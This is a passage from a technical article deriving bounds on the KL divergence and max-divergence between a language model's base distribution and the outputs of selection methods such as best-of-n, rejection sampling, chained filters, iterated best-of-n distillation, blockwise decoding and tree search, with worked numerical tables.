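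The first passing draw has the distribution π restricted to the passing set, and so does a random pick from all the passing draws. If nothing passes, both procedures return a draw from π restricted to the failing set. Stopping at the first passing draw therefore saves draws without changing the output distribution.

Selection therefore multiplies the probability of each passing output by P/p and that of each failing output by (1−P)/(1−p). The KL divergence is that between two coins, one that lands heads with probability P and one with probability p:

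$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=P\log\frac{P}{p}+(1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{1-p}$$

For a pass rate of 0.1 the values are as follows.

| Cap n | Chance of returning a pass | True KL (nats) | Best-of-n formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 0.958 | 2.03 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | 2.30 | 3.62 |

As n grows, the true divergence levels off at log 10, the divergence of rejection sampling without a cap, while the formula keeps growing. The formula also overestimates the divergence when n draws rarely include a success. With p = 0.001 and n = 10, the system nearly always returns a failure, and the true divergence is 0.014 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. All failing outputs have the same score, so selection can't favour the better ones among them. For max-divergence, the bound by expected draws is exact here, because a system that stops early makes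 P/p draws on average, which equals its largest density ratio.

Some systems return an error message instead of a failed output. Among the requests that get an answer, the outputs then have the same distribution as under full rejection sampling, so the divergence is log(1/p) regardless of the cap. With p = 0.001 and n = 10, each passing output is 1,000 times as likely among the answers as under the base distribution. The limit of n from the counting argument still holds across all requests, including the 99% that end in an error. An auditor studying a log of delivered answers should therefore use log(1/p), not log n.

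Capping the number of draws at n also biases the harmonic estimator. If the developer records H_n for each request on which all n draws fail, the estimate cannot exceed H_n. For n = 100, the estimate is at most 5.19 nats, even if the pass rate is one in a million and log(1/p) is 13.8.

With the fallible verifier from earlier, more draws eventually stop helping. If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* counts an empty result as a failure, the success rate is the share of accepted answers that are correct times the chance that at least one candidate is accepted. With the numbers above, the success rate is 0.51 at n = 10 and cannot exceed 0.67 for any n.

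### Win rate and the comparison at equal KL

Beirami and colleagues compare selection methods by *win rate*, the chance that a selected output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting half. With no selection, the win rate is 0.5.

For best-of-n with continuous scores, put the n draws and the fresh draw together. Each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the highest score, so best-of-n loses with probability 1/(n+1) and its win rate is

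$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound when scores can tie.

Now let rejection sampling accept only the top fraction p of the score distribution. The fresh draw falls below the threshold with probability 1 − p, and the returned output wins. Otherwise both have the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be ahead. The win rate is

$$(1-p)+\frac p2=1-\frac p2$$

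For continuous scores, best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.40 nats from the base model. Rejection sampling has the same divergence if it accepts only the top-scoring fraction p = e^(−1.403) ≈ 0.246 of outputs. A best-of-10 output scores higher than a base-model output 10/11 of the time, or 91%, compared with 88% for rejection sampling. But best-of-10 can make an output up to 10 times as likely as it is under the base model, while rejection sampling can make it at most 4.07 times as likely.

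| n | Shared KL (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Rejection win rate | Largest ratio, best-of-n | Largest ratio, rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.909 | 0.877 | 10 | 4.07 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 100 | 37.2 |
| 1000 | 5.909 | 0.9990 | 0.9986 | 1000 | 368 |

At equal KL divergence from the base model and for large n, rejection sampling loses to the base model about 36% more often than best-of-n does, but its largest density ratio is smaller by a factor of e. It also needs fewer draws, averaging 1/p, which equals its largest density ratio.

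If KL divergence is the right measure of movement, best-of-n is very hard to improve on. With continuous scores, the win rate is the average score quantile of the returned outputs, so the best distribution for a given KL divergence is the base tilted by the quantile. At 1.403 nats, that distribution wins 90.95% of the time and best-of-10 wins 90.91%. Beirami and colleagues also find the two close in plots of their examples. In the toy model with outputs A, B and C, best-of-3 has a win rate of 0.683 at 0.315 nats. Rejecting only A is worse on both measures, with a win rate of 0.65 at 0.357 nats.

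Rejection sampling does better than best-of-n when the limit is on max-divergence instead of KL divergence. If no output may become more than 10 times as likely, the highest possible win rate comes from making the top tenth of outputs 10 times as likely and never returning the rest, which is rejection sampling with p = 0.1. It wins 95% of the time, against 91% for best-of-10, and both use 10 draws on average, but its KL divergence is 0.9 nats higher. Beirami and colleagues likewise conclude that rejection raises the score more for a given amount of computation, and they leave open how best to combine the two methods. A developer worried about a general loss of capability might go by KL divergence and choose best-of-n. For rare catastrophic outputs the density ratio matters more, which favors rejection sampling.

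Best-of-n and rejection sampling differ less when the score is pass/fail, because best-of-n is then rejection sampling capped at n samples. Its win rate is ½ + (P − p)/2, where p is the probability that one sample passes and P is the probability that at least one of n does. For p = 0.1 and n = 10, the win rate is 0.776, well below the bound of 0.909. As n grows, it approaches 0.95, the win rate of uncapped rejection sampling.

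## Filters and selection rounds applied one after another

Many systems select more than once. A coding tool may throw out programs that do not compile, then programs that fail the tests, and return the first program that survives both checks. If it draws afresh after every failure, without telling the model what went wrong, this is rejection sampling on the set of outputs that pass every filter. The KL divergence and the max-divergence are then both exactly log(1/p), where p is the probability that a base draw passes all the filters. With A₁, …, A_k for the accepted sets,

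$$p=\pi(A_1)\;\pi(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots\pi(A_k\mid A_1\cap\dots\cap A_{k-1})$$

If pᵢ is the pass rate of filter i among outputs that passed the earlier filters, the bound on how far the filters together move the model's outputs is the sum of the terms log(1/pᵢ). Changing the order of the filters can change the individual terms but not their sum.

### Conditional pass rates

A developer who tests each filter separately on base outputs gets different pass rates than when the filters are applied in sequence, and these rates can mislead in either direction. Suppose two filters each pass half of the base outputs.

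| Relation between the filters | Probability of passing both | Second filter's rate among survivors | True cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.5 | log 4 = 1.386 |
| Identical | 0.5 | 1 | log 2 = 0.693 |
| Nearly incompatible | 0.01 | 0.02 | log 100 = 4.605 |

Using the separate rates would give log 4 in all three cases. In the last row, one filter might accept only short answers and the other only answers that cover every point in a long question. The logs of a running pipeline give the right rates, because each filter receives only what the earlier ones let through. If 5,000 of 10,000 drafts for a prompt pass the first filter and 100 of those 5,000 pass the second, the rates are 0.5 and 0.02.

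The filters' individual pass rates still bound the KL divergence from the base model. The chance of passing every filter is at most the lowest individual pass rate and at least 1 minus the sum of the failure rates. Ten filters that each reject 1% of base outputs produce a divergence between 0.010 and 0.105 nats, however their rejections overlap. There is no upper limit once the failure rates sum to 1 or more. For example, two filters that each reject half of base outputs may have no accepted output in common, and then the system never returns anything.

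Running the same filter twice moves the output distribution no further than running it once if the filter always gives the same text the same verdict. A second run does move it further if the verifier errs at random on each call. The verifier in the previous section accepted correct answers with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.05, and 10% of the model's answers were correct. If the system requires two independent acceptances, 62% of the answers that passed the first call also pass the second. The share of correct answers among those returned rises from 67% to 97%, and the KL divergence rises from 0.93 to 2.12 nats.

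### Winners of winners

Now suppose a system draws ten answers and keeps the best, repeats this until it has ten winners, and returns the best of the winners by the same score. The result is the best of all 100 draws. The exact best-of-n distribution from Beirami and colleagues gives the same answer. A best-of-n winner scores no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, so best-of-m among such winners returns y with probability

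$$\big(F(y)^n\big)^m-\big(F^-(y)^n\big)^m=F(y)^{nm}-F^-(y)^{nm}$$

which is best-of-nm. With continuous scores, the KL divergence for the 100 draws is 3.615 nats. Adding the best-of-n formula's values for the two stages gives only 2 × 1.403, or 2.805. The shortfall is (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/m) for any n and m.

If the two stages use different scores, the returned output is still one of nm independent base draws, so no density ratio exceeds nm. The best-of-n formula at nm also still bounds the KL divergence, because that bound holds for any rule for selecting one of nm independent draws. The movement can be much smaller when the scores conflict. Suppose n = m = 10 and the second stage returns the worst of the ten first-stage winners by the first stage's score. No output becomes more than 4.9 times as likely, and the KL divergence is 1.07 nats, compared with the bound of 3.615.

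The bound depends on the number of base draws, not the number of comparisons. A developer who draws 20 answers and forms ten overlapping groups of ten from them can use the formula at n = 20, which gives 2.046 nats.

### When KL divergences add

Write π₀ for the base distribution, π₁ for the distribution after the first stage and π₂ for the distribution after the second. For any output, the log density ratios of the two stages add up to the log ratio of the whole process. Averaging over the final outputs gives

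$$D_{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_0)=D_{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_2}\left[\log\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The last term resembles the first stage's KL divergence, but it averages over the *final* outputs. If the first stage is a filter with pass rate p, the log ratio is log(1/p) for every output that passes, so the last term equals the first stage's divergence and the two stages' divergences add exactly. For example, a system that collects ten outputs that passed a filter with p = 0.2 and returns the best of them has a KL divergence of at most 1.403 + 1.609 = 3.012 nats.

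When the stages are reversed, a system takes the best of n draws, tests that winner, and starts again with n new draws if the winner fails. Best-of-n raises an output's probability by at most a factor of n. The filter then multiplies the probability of each output that passes by 1/p, where p is the fraction of winners that pass. The max-divergence, and therefore the KL divergence, is at most log n + log(1/p).

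One can't replace log n in this bound with the smaller best-of-n formula. Suppose best-of-10 is followed by a filter that accepts the top 1% of base outputs by the same continuous score. The best-of-10 winner passes with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 0.0956, so the bound is 2.303 + 2.347 = 4.650 nats. Every returned output comes from the top 1%, so the true KL divergence is at least log 100, or 4.605 nats. Replacing log n with the best-of-n formula would give 3.750 nats, which is less than the true divergence.

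Using the filter's pass rate on base outputs can also make the bound too small. If the score rewards flattery and the filter checks honesty, half of the base outputs might pass but only 5% of the winners. For n = 10, the correct bound is log 10 + log 20, or 5.30 nats, while the base pass rate would give log 10 + log 2, or 3.00 nats.

### A rare event over two rounds

Adding the KL divergences of successive rounds can produce much larger errors when a developer trains a model on selected outputs, selects from the trained model, and trains again. Suppose an event has probability 10⁻⁶ under the base model, 0.01 after the first round and 0.5 after the second, and each round multiplies the probabilities of all outputs in the event by one factor and those of all other outputs by another. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats for the first round and 1.61 for the second, which sum to 1.70, but the KL divergence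 from the base model to the final one is 6.21 nats.

The first round made the event 10,000 times as likely, a log ratio of 9.21. Only 1% of that round's outputs have this ratio, so it adds little to the round's KL divergence. After the second round, half of the outputs have it, so the average first-round log ratio is correspondingly larger.

No formula that uses only the KL divergences of the two rounds can bound the total divergence from the base model. Suppose a long text has probability e^(−10,000) under the base model, 10⁻⁵ after one round and 0.01 after the next. The rounds have KL divergences of 0.10 and 0.06 nats, but the total is 99.9 nats. Adding the two divergences can also overstate the total, since the second round may undo the first.

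### Bounds that hold over several rounds

Max-divergences can be added safely. Write D_∞ for the max-divergence. For every output y,

$$\frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)}\cdot\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\;\le\;e^{D_\infty(\pi_2\|\pi_1)}\,e^{D_\infty(\pi_1\|\pi_0)}$$

and taking the log of the largest ratio on the left gives

$$D_\infty(\pi_2\|\pi_0)\;\le\;D_\infty(\pi_2\|\pi_1)+D_\infty(\pi_1\|\pi_0)$$

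In the example with the one-in-a-million event, the two terms are log 10,000 and log 50, which add up to log 500,000, or 13.12 nats. The sum is exact because the same outputs have the largest ratio in both rounds. *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) notes that if the max-divergence between two distributions is taken in each direction, the larger of the two values is a true distance. This distance is infinite for a filter that rules out even one output.

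A sharper rule for KL divergence needs the max-divergence only for the earlier round. In the identity for D_KL(π₂‖π₀) above, an average log ratio is at most the largest one, so

$$D_{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_0)\;\le\;D_{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)+D_\infty(\pi_1\|\pi_0)$$

The total KL divergence after k rounds is at most the KL divergence of the last round plus the max-divergences of all earlier rounds. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) proves the same rule with Rényi divergence of any order α above 1 in place of KL divergence. When the last round supplies the max-divergence instead, the paper's inequality multiplies that term by α/(α−1), which grows without limit as α approaches 1, the KL case.

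For the one-in-a-million event the mixed rule gives 1.61 + 9.21, or 10.82 nats, against a true value of 6.21. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) has an alternative for cases where the largest ratio is extreme:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_0)\;\le\;2\,D_{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)+\log\big(1+\chi^2(\pi_1\|\pi_0)\big)$$

The last term is the Rényi divergence of order 2. Here the inequality gives 7.84 nats, which is closer to the true value. But for two stages of best-of-10, the inequality gives 4.47 nats, while the mixed rule gives 3.71, only 0.09 above the true value. The largest ratio for best-of-n is modest, so the mixed rule loses little accuracy by using it.

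Bounds on finite-order divergences grow quickly when chained. In privacy research, such a chain arises when one changes several people's records, one person at a time. According to *Renyi Differential Privacy*, if each change shifts the output distribution by at most ε in max-divergence, four changes shift it by at most 4ε. If each change is instead limited to ε in Rényi divergence of order α, the bound for four changes is 9ε, and it holds only at order α/4.

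### Why training breaks the structural bound

The rules above need a bound for every step in the chain, including training. The counting argument applies to selection because selection returns outputs that the base model produced, but it doesn't apply to what a network generates after being trained to imitate those outputs.

Training can move a model a long way without any selection. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 of its own unselected samples, each with base probability 10⁻²⁰, and the model memorises them, so that it now returns each with probability 10⁻⁴. The density ratio is 10¹⁶, and the KL divergence is 36.8 nats. The counting bound holds on average over the training sets the developer might have drawn, but the deployed model comes from only one of them.

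A trained model can also assign probability to outputs that selection never returned. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence *from* the selected distribution *to* the model, which hardly penalises such outputs. Suppose 99% of a trained model's answers follow the best-of-n distribution and 1% are one odd text with base probability 10⁻²⁰. The divergence that training minimises is about 0.01 nats, but the odd text is 10¹⁸ times as likely as under the base model, so the max-divergence is 41 nats.

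The opposite direction is more informative. If ρ is the exact best-of-n distribution and q the trained model, the mixed rule gives

$$D_{KL}(q\|\pi)\;\le\;D_{KL}(q\|\rho)+\log n$$

so a developer who can estimate the first term has a bound for one round. Sessa and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and in a summarisation experiment they estimated both with 32 samples per prompt. A second round of training needs more. The first trained model is now an intermediate link, so the rule requires its *max-divergence* from ρ, and no sample can establish that.

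*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyses repeated exact reweighting, where each round multiplies every output's probability by an exponential of its score and the result becomes the reference for the next round. After several rounds, an output's probability is proportional to its probability under the initial model times the product of these exponentials. If the initial model gives a correct answer with probability zero, no number of exact rounds can produce one, but a rare correct answer becomes more common with each round. A real network only approximates the reweighted distribution, so it may start producing answers that exact reweighting never could.

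When both models' probabilities are available, the practical solution is to measure the distance between them. The method of Amini and colleagues compares next-token distributions position by position, and it works between an original model and any later version. The structural bound still holds for a final selection step, but it only limits the distance from the latest model. Best-of-10 from a heavily trained model is within 1.403 nats of that model, however far the trained model is from the original.

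### Iterated best-of-n distillation

BOND, a method from Sessa and colleagues, repeats best-of-n selection by design. It trains a model to imitate best-of-n applied to a second model, called the anchor, then replaces the anchor with the trained model and repeats. If the imitation were perfect in every round, k rounds would be equivalent to taking the best of nᵏ draws from the original model, even though each round needs only a small n. The table shows this ideal case for n = 2 and continuous scores.

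| Rounds | Equivalent number of draws | True KL (nats) | Sum of the rounds' KL | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.497 | 0.966 | 2.966 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.932 | 1.931 | 6.431 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12.863 | 3.863 | 13.363 |

Ordinary best-of-n needs a million draws per answer to get as far as the last row. An ideally distilled model gets there with one.

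In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove that exact iteration converges to the base distribution restricted to its top-scoring outputs. Rejection sampling that accepts only those outputs gives the same distribution. Its KL divergence from the base is log(1/ε), where ε is the total base probability of those outputs. This divergence can be large for a language model. If the only top-scoring answer is a 200-token text in which each token has probability 0.8, the divergence is 44.6 nats. After 64 exact rounds of best-of-2, the model would return that text more than half the time.

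Their own method, WIND, aims at a target with a built-in limit. The target π* is the distribution that does best on its win rate against π* itself, minus β times its KL divergence from the base. A short argument then bounds how far the target can be from the base. The target's win rate against itself is ½, so its total is ½ − β·D_KL(π*‖π). The base distribution pays no KL penalty, so its total is at least 0, and the target must do at least as well. Hence

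$$D_{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\beta}$$

For β = 0.1, this bound is 5 nats, however many rounds the training takes. The target's probabilities are proportional to π(y)·exp(w(y)/β), where w(y) is y's win rate against the target. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the target's max-divergence from π is at most 1/β, or 10 nats for the same β.

This bound doesn't carry over to the trained model. Yang and colleagues prove that training converges, but their theorem bounds the KL divergence from the target to the model, which can be small even if the model sometimes produces texts that are very unlikely under the target. They also have to assume that the average squared density ratio between each trained model and the base stays below some constant C, which caps the Rényi divergence of order 2. If this held with a known C, the output of a final best-of-10 step would be at most 2.81 + log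 C nats from the base, by the inequality from *Shifted Composition III*. But the selection procedure doesn't guarantee that the networks satisfy this assumption.

They tested WIND on Llama-3-8B-Instruct over three rounds, with 20,000 prompts per round. The model's GSM8K score rose from 75.8 after the first round to 77.2 after the third. They report benchmark scores and running times but no KL divergence from the starting model, so we can't compare how far the models moved with any theoretical distance.

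Sessa and colleagues did track KL divergence. In the summarisation experiment, they replaced the anchor every 1,000 training steps and used n = 2 or 4. Single-round training with n = 4, 8 or 16 soon stopped improving, while the iterated version kept gaining reward and moving away from the original model. Both had about the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

J-BOND, the version for larger experiments, uses n = 2 and replaces exact quantities with estimates that take less compute. For each prompt, it draws two answers from the anchor and one from the model in training. It trains the model towards the better anchor answer, and gives the model's own answer a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both. The penalty is set so that its average is right for an answer of median quality, but it is too small for very bad answers. Best-of-2 should make an answer at the anchor's first percentile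 0.02 times as likely, but optimising only the penalty and its KL term would make it about 0.13 times as likely. Therefore, k rounds of J-BOND don't exactly match best-of-2ᵏ.

On Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues describe a "stable and linear KL increase". Exact iteration of best-of-2 would also look linear, since each round eventually adds log 2, or 0.693 nats. But the slope depends on details of training that a count of rounds leaves out. The researchers compared two anchors that moved at roughly the same speed, one replaced every 50 steps and one whose weights followed a moving average of the model's. Both runs gained reward at the same rate, but the moving average led to a significantly lower KL divergence. In a test on Gemma 2B, an extra penalty for moving away from the anchor also slowed the drift.

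*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) also measures KL divergence from the base model, over repeated rounds of training Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics. A teacher model averaged 73.8 on the tests, and a student distilled from it averaged 71.1 with a quarter of the KL divergence. With a distillation step in each round, performance rose steadily over three rounds. When the researchers skipped distillation and continued training from two teacher checkpoints, at KL divergences of 0.022 and 0.041, they found steady improvement difficult. If those values are averages per token, as figures this small often are, they correspond to 22 and 41 nats over a 1,000-token answer.

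## Step-by-step selection and tree search

The procedures described so far choose among finished outputs. A system can also select during generation, by drawing several versions of the next sentence or reasoning step, keeping the promising ones and continuing from there. Each choice shifts the output distribution a little, and the shifts accumulate as the text gets longer.

### Blockwise best-of-n

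Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced blockwise best-of-n in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. The system draws n candidates for the next block of, say, 16 tokens. A *prefix scorer*, trained to predict the reward a text will receive if the base model finishes it, rates each candidate together with the text before it. The system keeps the top-rated block and repeats the process from the longer text until a kept block ends the text. A user can start reading once the first block is chosen, whereas ordinary best-of-n has to finish all n outputs first.

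Beirami and colleagues bound the divergence in their Theorem B.1. If the returned text has L tokens and each block has B, then

$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\!\left[\left\lceil \frac{L}{B}\right\rceil\right]\left(\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

The half-brackets round up, so the first factor is the mean number of blocks.

To prove this, write the text as blocks x₁, x₂, … and let empty blocks follow its end. Applying the chain rule once per block gives

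$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{t\ge1}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim\rho}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\rho(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where x_{<t} stands for the blocks before block t. (*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the same decomposition for single tokens.) If the text has not ended before block t, the system returns one of n independent draws from the base model's distribution for that block, so the best-of-n formula bounds the divergence in the brackets. If the text has ended, both distributions give an empty block with certainty and the divergence is zero. Term t is therefore at most the formula times the probability that the text has at least t blocks. These probabilities sum to the mean number of blocks.

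The scores may also depend on candidates discarded in earlier blocks. Given any history, the next block is still one of n fresh draws, and because KL divergence is convex, averaging over histories cannot raise it above the value the formula gives.

The mean number of blocks is calculated over *returned* texts. In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward. Such a reward lengthens the returned texts, so an auditor who counts blocks in unselected texts gets too small a bound. If unselected texts average 5 blocks and returned texts average 20, the bound for n = 4 is 12.7 nats, not 3.2.

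### How researchers use the bound

Mudgal and colleagues plotted reward against this bound and focused on values below 10 nats, because models above that show clear signs of overfitting to the scorer. They found that blockwise selection reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. Using fewer candidates does not necessarily reduce divergence, however. Best-of-60 has a ceiling of 3.11 nats, while blockwise best-of-6 has a ceiling of 0.96 nats per block, so the blockwise total is higher once the text has four blocks.

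Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) report a larger set of values in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. Their method, RMOD, is meant to make replies both helpful and harmless. For each block, it draws several candidates, computes weights that favour whichever objective is doing worse, and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted score. The base model was Gemma-2-2b-it, and replies had at most 256 tokens. The table gives the bounds in nats and the reward on the objective that did worse.

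| Candidates per block | KL bound, 16-token blocks | Reward | KL bound, 256-token blocks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.87 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 9.43 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 18.11 | 1.13 | 1.94 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 27.73 | 1.27 | 3.02 | 0.80 |

The KL columns contain upper bounds. Son and colleagues write that there is "no straightforward way" to evaluate the KL divergence of blockwise methods, so they use the bound from Beirami and colleagues. Dividing the 16-token values by the best-of-n formula gives about 15 blocks per reply, as expected. The 256-token values imply about 1.6 blocks, although a reply of at most 256 tokens fits into one. With one block, the bounds would range from 0.19 to 1.84 nats. The published values are higher, so they are still valid upper bounds.

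Theorem B.1 assumes a fixed ranking of blocks, which RMOD lacks because its weights depend on all the candidates for a block. The bounds still hold because the best-of-n formula applies to every rule for choosing among independent draws.

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model on RMOD's replies, using 16 candidates and 16-token blocks. They estimated by sampling that the copy diverged from the base by 8.48 nats, and its reward was 1.00. This suggests that 27.73 is far above RMOD's true divergence, but the copy imitates RMOD imperfectly, so RMOD's true divergence may differ from 8.48. A model they trained by reinforcement learning on both rewards had an estimated divergence of 336 nats and a reward of only 0.78.

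Plotting a bound for one method beside an estimate for another makes the first method look farther from the base than it is. Comparisons within the table need similar caution. Choosing among 16 whole replies gives more reward (0.80) than choosing between two candidates for every short block (0.68), at about the same bound. But the short-block bound is probably looser, so the table can't show which method moves the model less for a given reward.

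### A bound for any tree

Blockwise best-of-n follows a single path. More general searches keep several partial outputs, return to ones they left earlier, or look several steps ahead before choosing. The branching number b_t is the largest number of continuations the search draws from any one partial output at step t.

Suppose we draw every continuation in advance, starting with b₁ opening blocks, then b₂ continuations of each, and so on for T steps. The tree has N = b₁b₂⋯b_T complete paths, and the search reaches some of them. Whether we draw a continuation in advance or during the search makes no difference, because the draw depends only on the text before it. *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fixes the random draws in a similar way to compare a narrow search with a wider one.

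Each path, taken on its own, is an ordinary sample from the base model. The search returns one of the N paths, and the counting argument allows draws to depend on one another, so for any set A of outputs

$$\rho(A)\;\le\;b_1b_2\cdots b_T\;\pi(A)$$

The max-divergence is at most the sum of the logs of the branching numbers, regardless of how the search scores or prunes partial outputs or the order in which it expands them. When texts end at different depths, only the steps on a text's own path count towards the bound on its density ratio, because the expected number of copies of the text in the tree is its base probability times the product of the branching numbers along that path.

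For KL divergence we can subtract almost one nat, provided that continuations of the same partial output are independent. Suppose every continuation x of some partial output z has M complete paths below it, and that all M miss A with probability at least (1 − π(A|x))^M. This is trivially true when x is a complete output and M = 1. If z has b continuations, the probability that all bM paths below z miss A is at least

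$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(1-\pi(A\mid x))^{M}\big]\Big)^{b}\;\ge\;\big(1-\pi(A\mid z)\big)^{bM}$$

where the inequality holds because (1 − p)^M is convex in p. Working back to the root gives ρ(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − π(A))^N, which is the condition that N independent draws satisfy. The proof of the best-of-n formula for arbitrary rules used only that condition, so

$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

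Theorem B.1 assumes that the system commits to one block before it draws the next, so its smaller bound does not extend to searches that keep several partial outputs. For example, if a search draws two continuations of each partial output at each of two steps, and the base model always writes the same opening block, the four resulting paths are four independent draws of the second block. A search that returns the best of them can have a divergence of 0.636 nats, while two steps of blockwise best-of-2 can't exceed 0.386.

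### Thirty draws, spent in different ways

The log of the total number of samples a search draws is an unreliable bound on how far the search moves a model's outputs. For a text of ten blocks and a budget of 30 block draws, it would give log 30, or 3.40 nats.

| Use of the 30 draws | Max-divergence bound (nats) | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Three whole outputs, return the best | 1.10 | 0.43 |
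| Three candidates for each block, keep one | 10.99 | 4.32 |
| Twelve candidates for the opening block, two for each later block | 8.72 | 3.31 |
| As many candidates for each block as the system likes, keep one | 17.22 | 10.99 |

Sampling three whole outputs gives three texts to choose from, whereas with three candidates for each of ten blocks, the tree drawn in advance contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 texts, and the max-divergence bound is 10·log 3. Beirami and colleagues describe this effect as an exponentially larger effective n. A developer would need about 203 whole outputs, or 2,030 block draws, to raise the best-of-n formula to 4.32 nats.

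An example shows that the large ratio is attainable. Suppose a text has ten blocks, each with probability 0.01 given the blocks before it, so the whole text has probability 10⁻²⁰. A scorer that favours this text will pick its next block whenever at least one of the three candidates matches, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99³, or 0.0297. The system then returns the whole text with probability 0.0297¹⁰, about 53,400 times its base probability, whereas choosing the best of three whole outputs can at most triple that base probability.

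The third row follows the idea in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which varies the number of candidates from block to block. The max-divergence bound is the sum of the logs of these numbers. For a fixed total number of candidates, this sum is largest when every block gets the same number, so concentrating draws on the opening lowers the bound.

In the last row, the system decides as it goes how many candidates to draw, and the product of average branching numbers no longer bounds the density ratio. To find the right count, number the draws from 1 to 30 in the order the system makes them. A returned text uses ten of them, in increasing order. For any fixed choice of ten positions, the probability that those draws spell out a particular text y is at most π(y). There are

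$$\binom{30}{10}=30{,}045{,}015$$

such choices, so no density ratio exceeds this number, whose log is 17.22. An attacker can come close to it with a rare target text, by drawing candidates for each block until one matches and spending whatever is left on later blocks. For KL divergence, the bound by mean number of draws applies to each block in turn. The ten means add up to at most 30, so the sum of their logs is at most 10·log 3.

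### Beam search

*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial outputs at each step. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) describes a common version for language models. This version draws N first steps, scores them, keeps the best N/B, draws B continuations of each to get N candidates again, and repeats. The branching number is N at the first step and B at each later step, so the density ratio over T steps is at most N·B^(T−1).

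With N = 8, B = 2 and ten steps, the largest possible ratio is 8 × 2⁹ = 4,096. The max-divergence is at most 8.32 nats and the KL divergence at most 7.32. Log 8, or 2.08 nats, is not a valid bound, because the eight complete candidates at the end of the search have survived nine earlier rounds of pruning.

The same paper proposes reallocating draws among partial outputs according to how uncertain their scores are. The branching number is then the largest number of draws that one partial output can receive. If one partial output could receive all eight draws at every step, the ceiling would rise to 10·log 8, or 20.8 nats, for the same total number of draws.

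According to *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), best-of-n is beam search with depth one, and picking the maximum of noisy scores favours candidates whose scores are too high. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a larger search can lower performance when the scorer no longer matches the generating model. The bound on how far selection moves the outputs holds however bad the scorer is, but a wider beam can still return worse answers.

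In older work on translation, "beam search" refers to a different algorithm. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes it as extending each kept text by every token in the vocabulary and keeping the K most probable results. It samples nothing, so it always returns the same text y, which has density ratio 1/π(y). With K = 1, if the search returns a 200-token text in which each token has probability 0.8, the output is 44.6 nats from the base, even though the search never kept more than one candidate. An auditor therefore has to check that a search samples its continuations before applying the tree bound.

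### Monte Carlo tree search and rollouts

*Monte Carlo tree search* grows its tree unevenly. In each cycle it moves down from the root towards promising partial outputs, samples a new continuation where it stops, estimates its quality, and updates the averages along the path. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) uses this search to align a language model's outputs without retraining the model.

If the search allows at most c continuations of any partial output, the density ratio of a T-step text is at most c^T, however many cycles the search runs. For c = 3 and ten steps, the max-divergence is at most 10.99 nats. Without a cap, the search can keep returning to one partial output until it draws a particular continuation, so the count of positions from the last row of the table applies instead. If each of 200 cycles draws one continuation, the density ratio of a ten-step text is at most the number of ways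 to choose 10 positions from 200, which gives a max-divergence of at most 37.65 nats.

Many searches score a partial output by completing it several times and averaging the scores of the completions, which are called *rollouts*. Rollouts count as branches only if the search may return one of them. Otherwise, they are part of the scorer.

Suppose a system draws three opening paragraphs, writes 100 rollouts from each, chooses the paragraph with the best average, and then writes a fresh continuation. No text becomes more than three times as likely as it was under the original model, so the max-divergence is at most log 3, or 1.10 nats, even though the system generated 300 rollouts. If the system instead returns the best of those rollouts, the bound is log 300, or 5.70 nats. Some programs save tokens by reusing the opening steps of a rollout as branches of the tree, and those steps also count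 as candidates in the bound.

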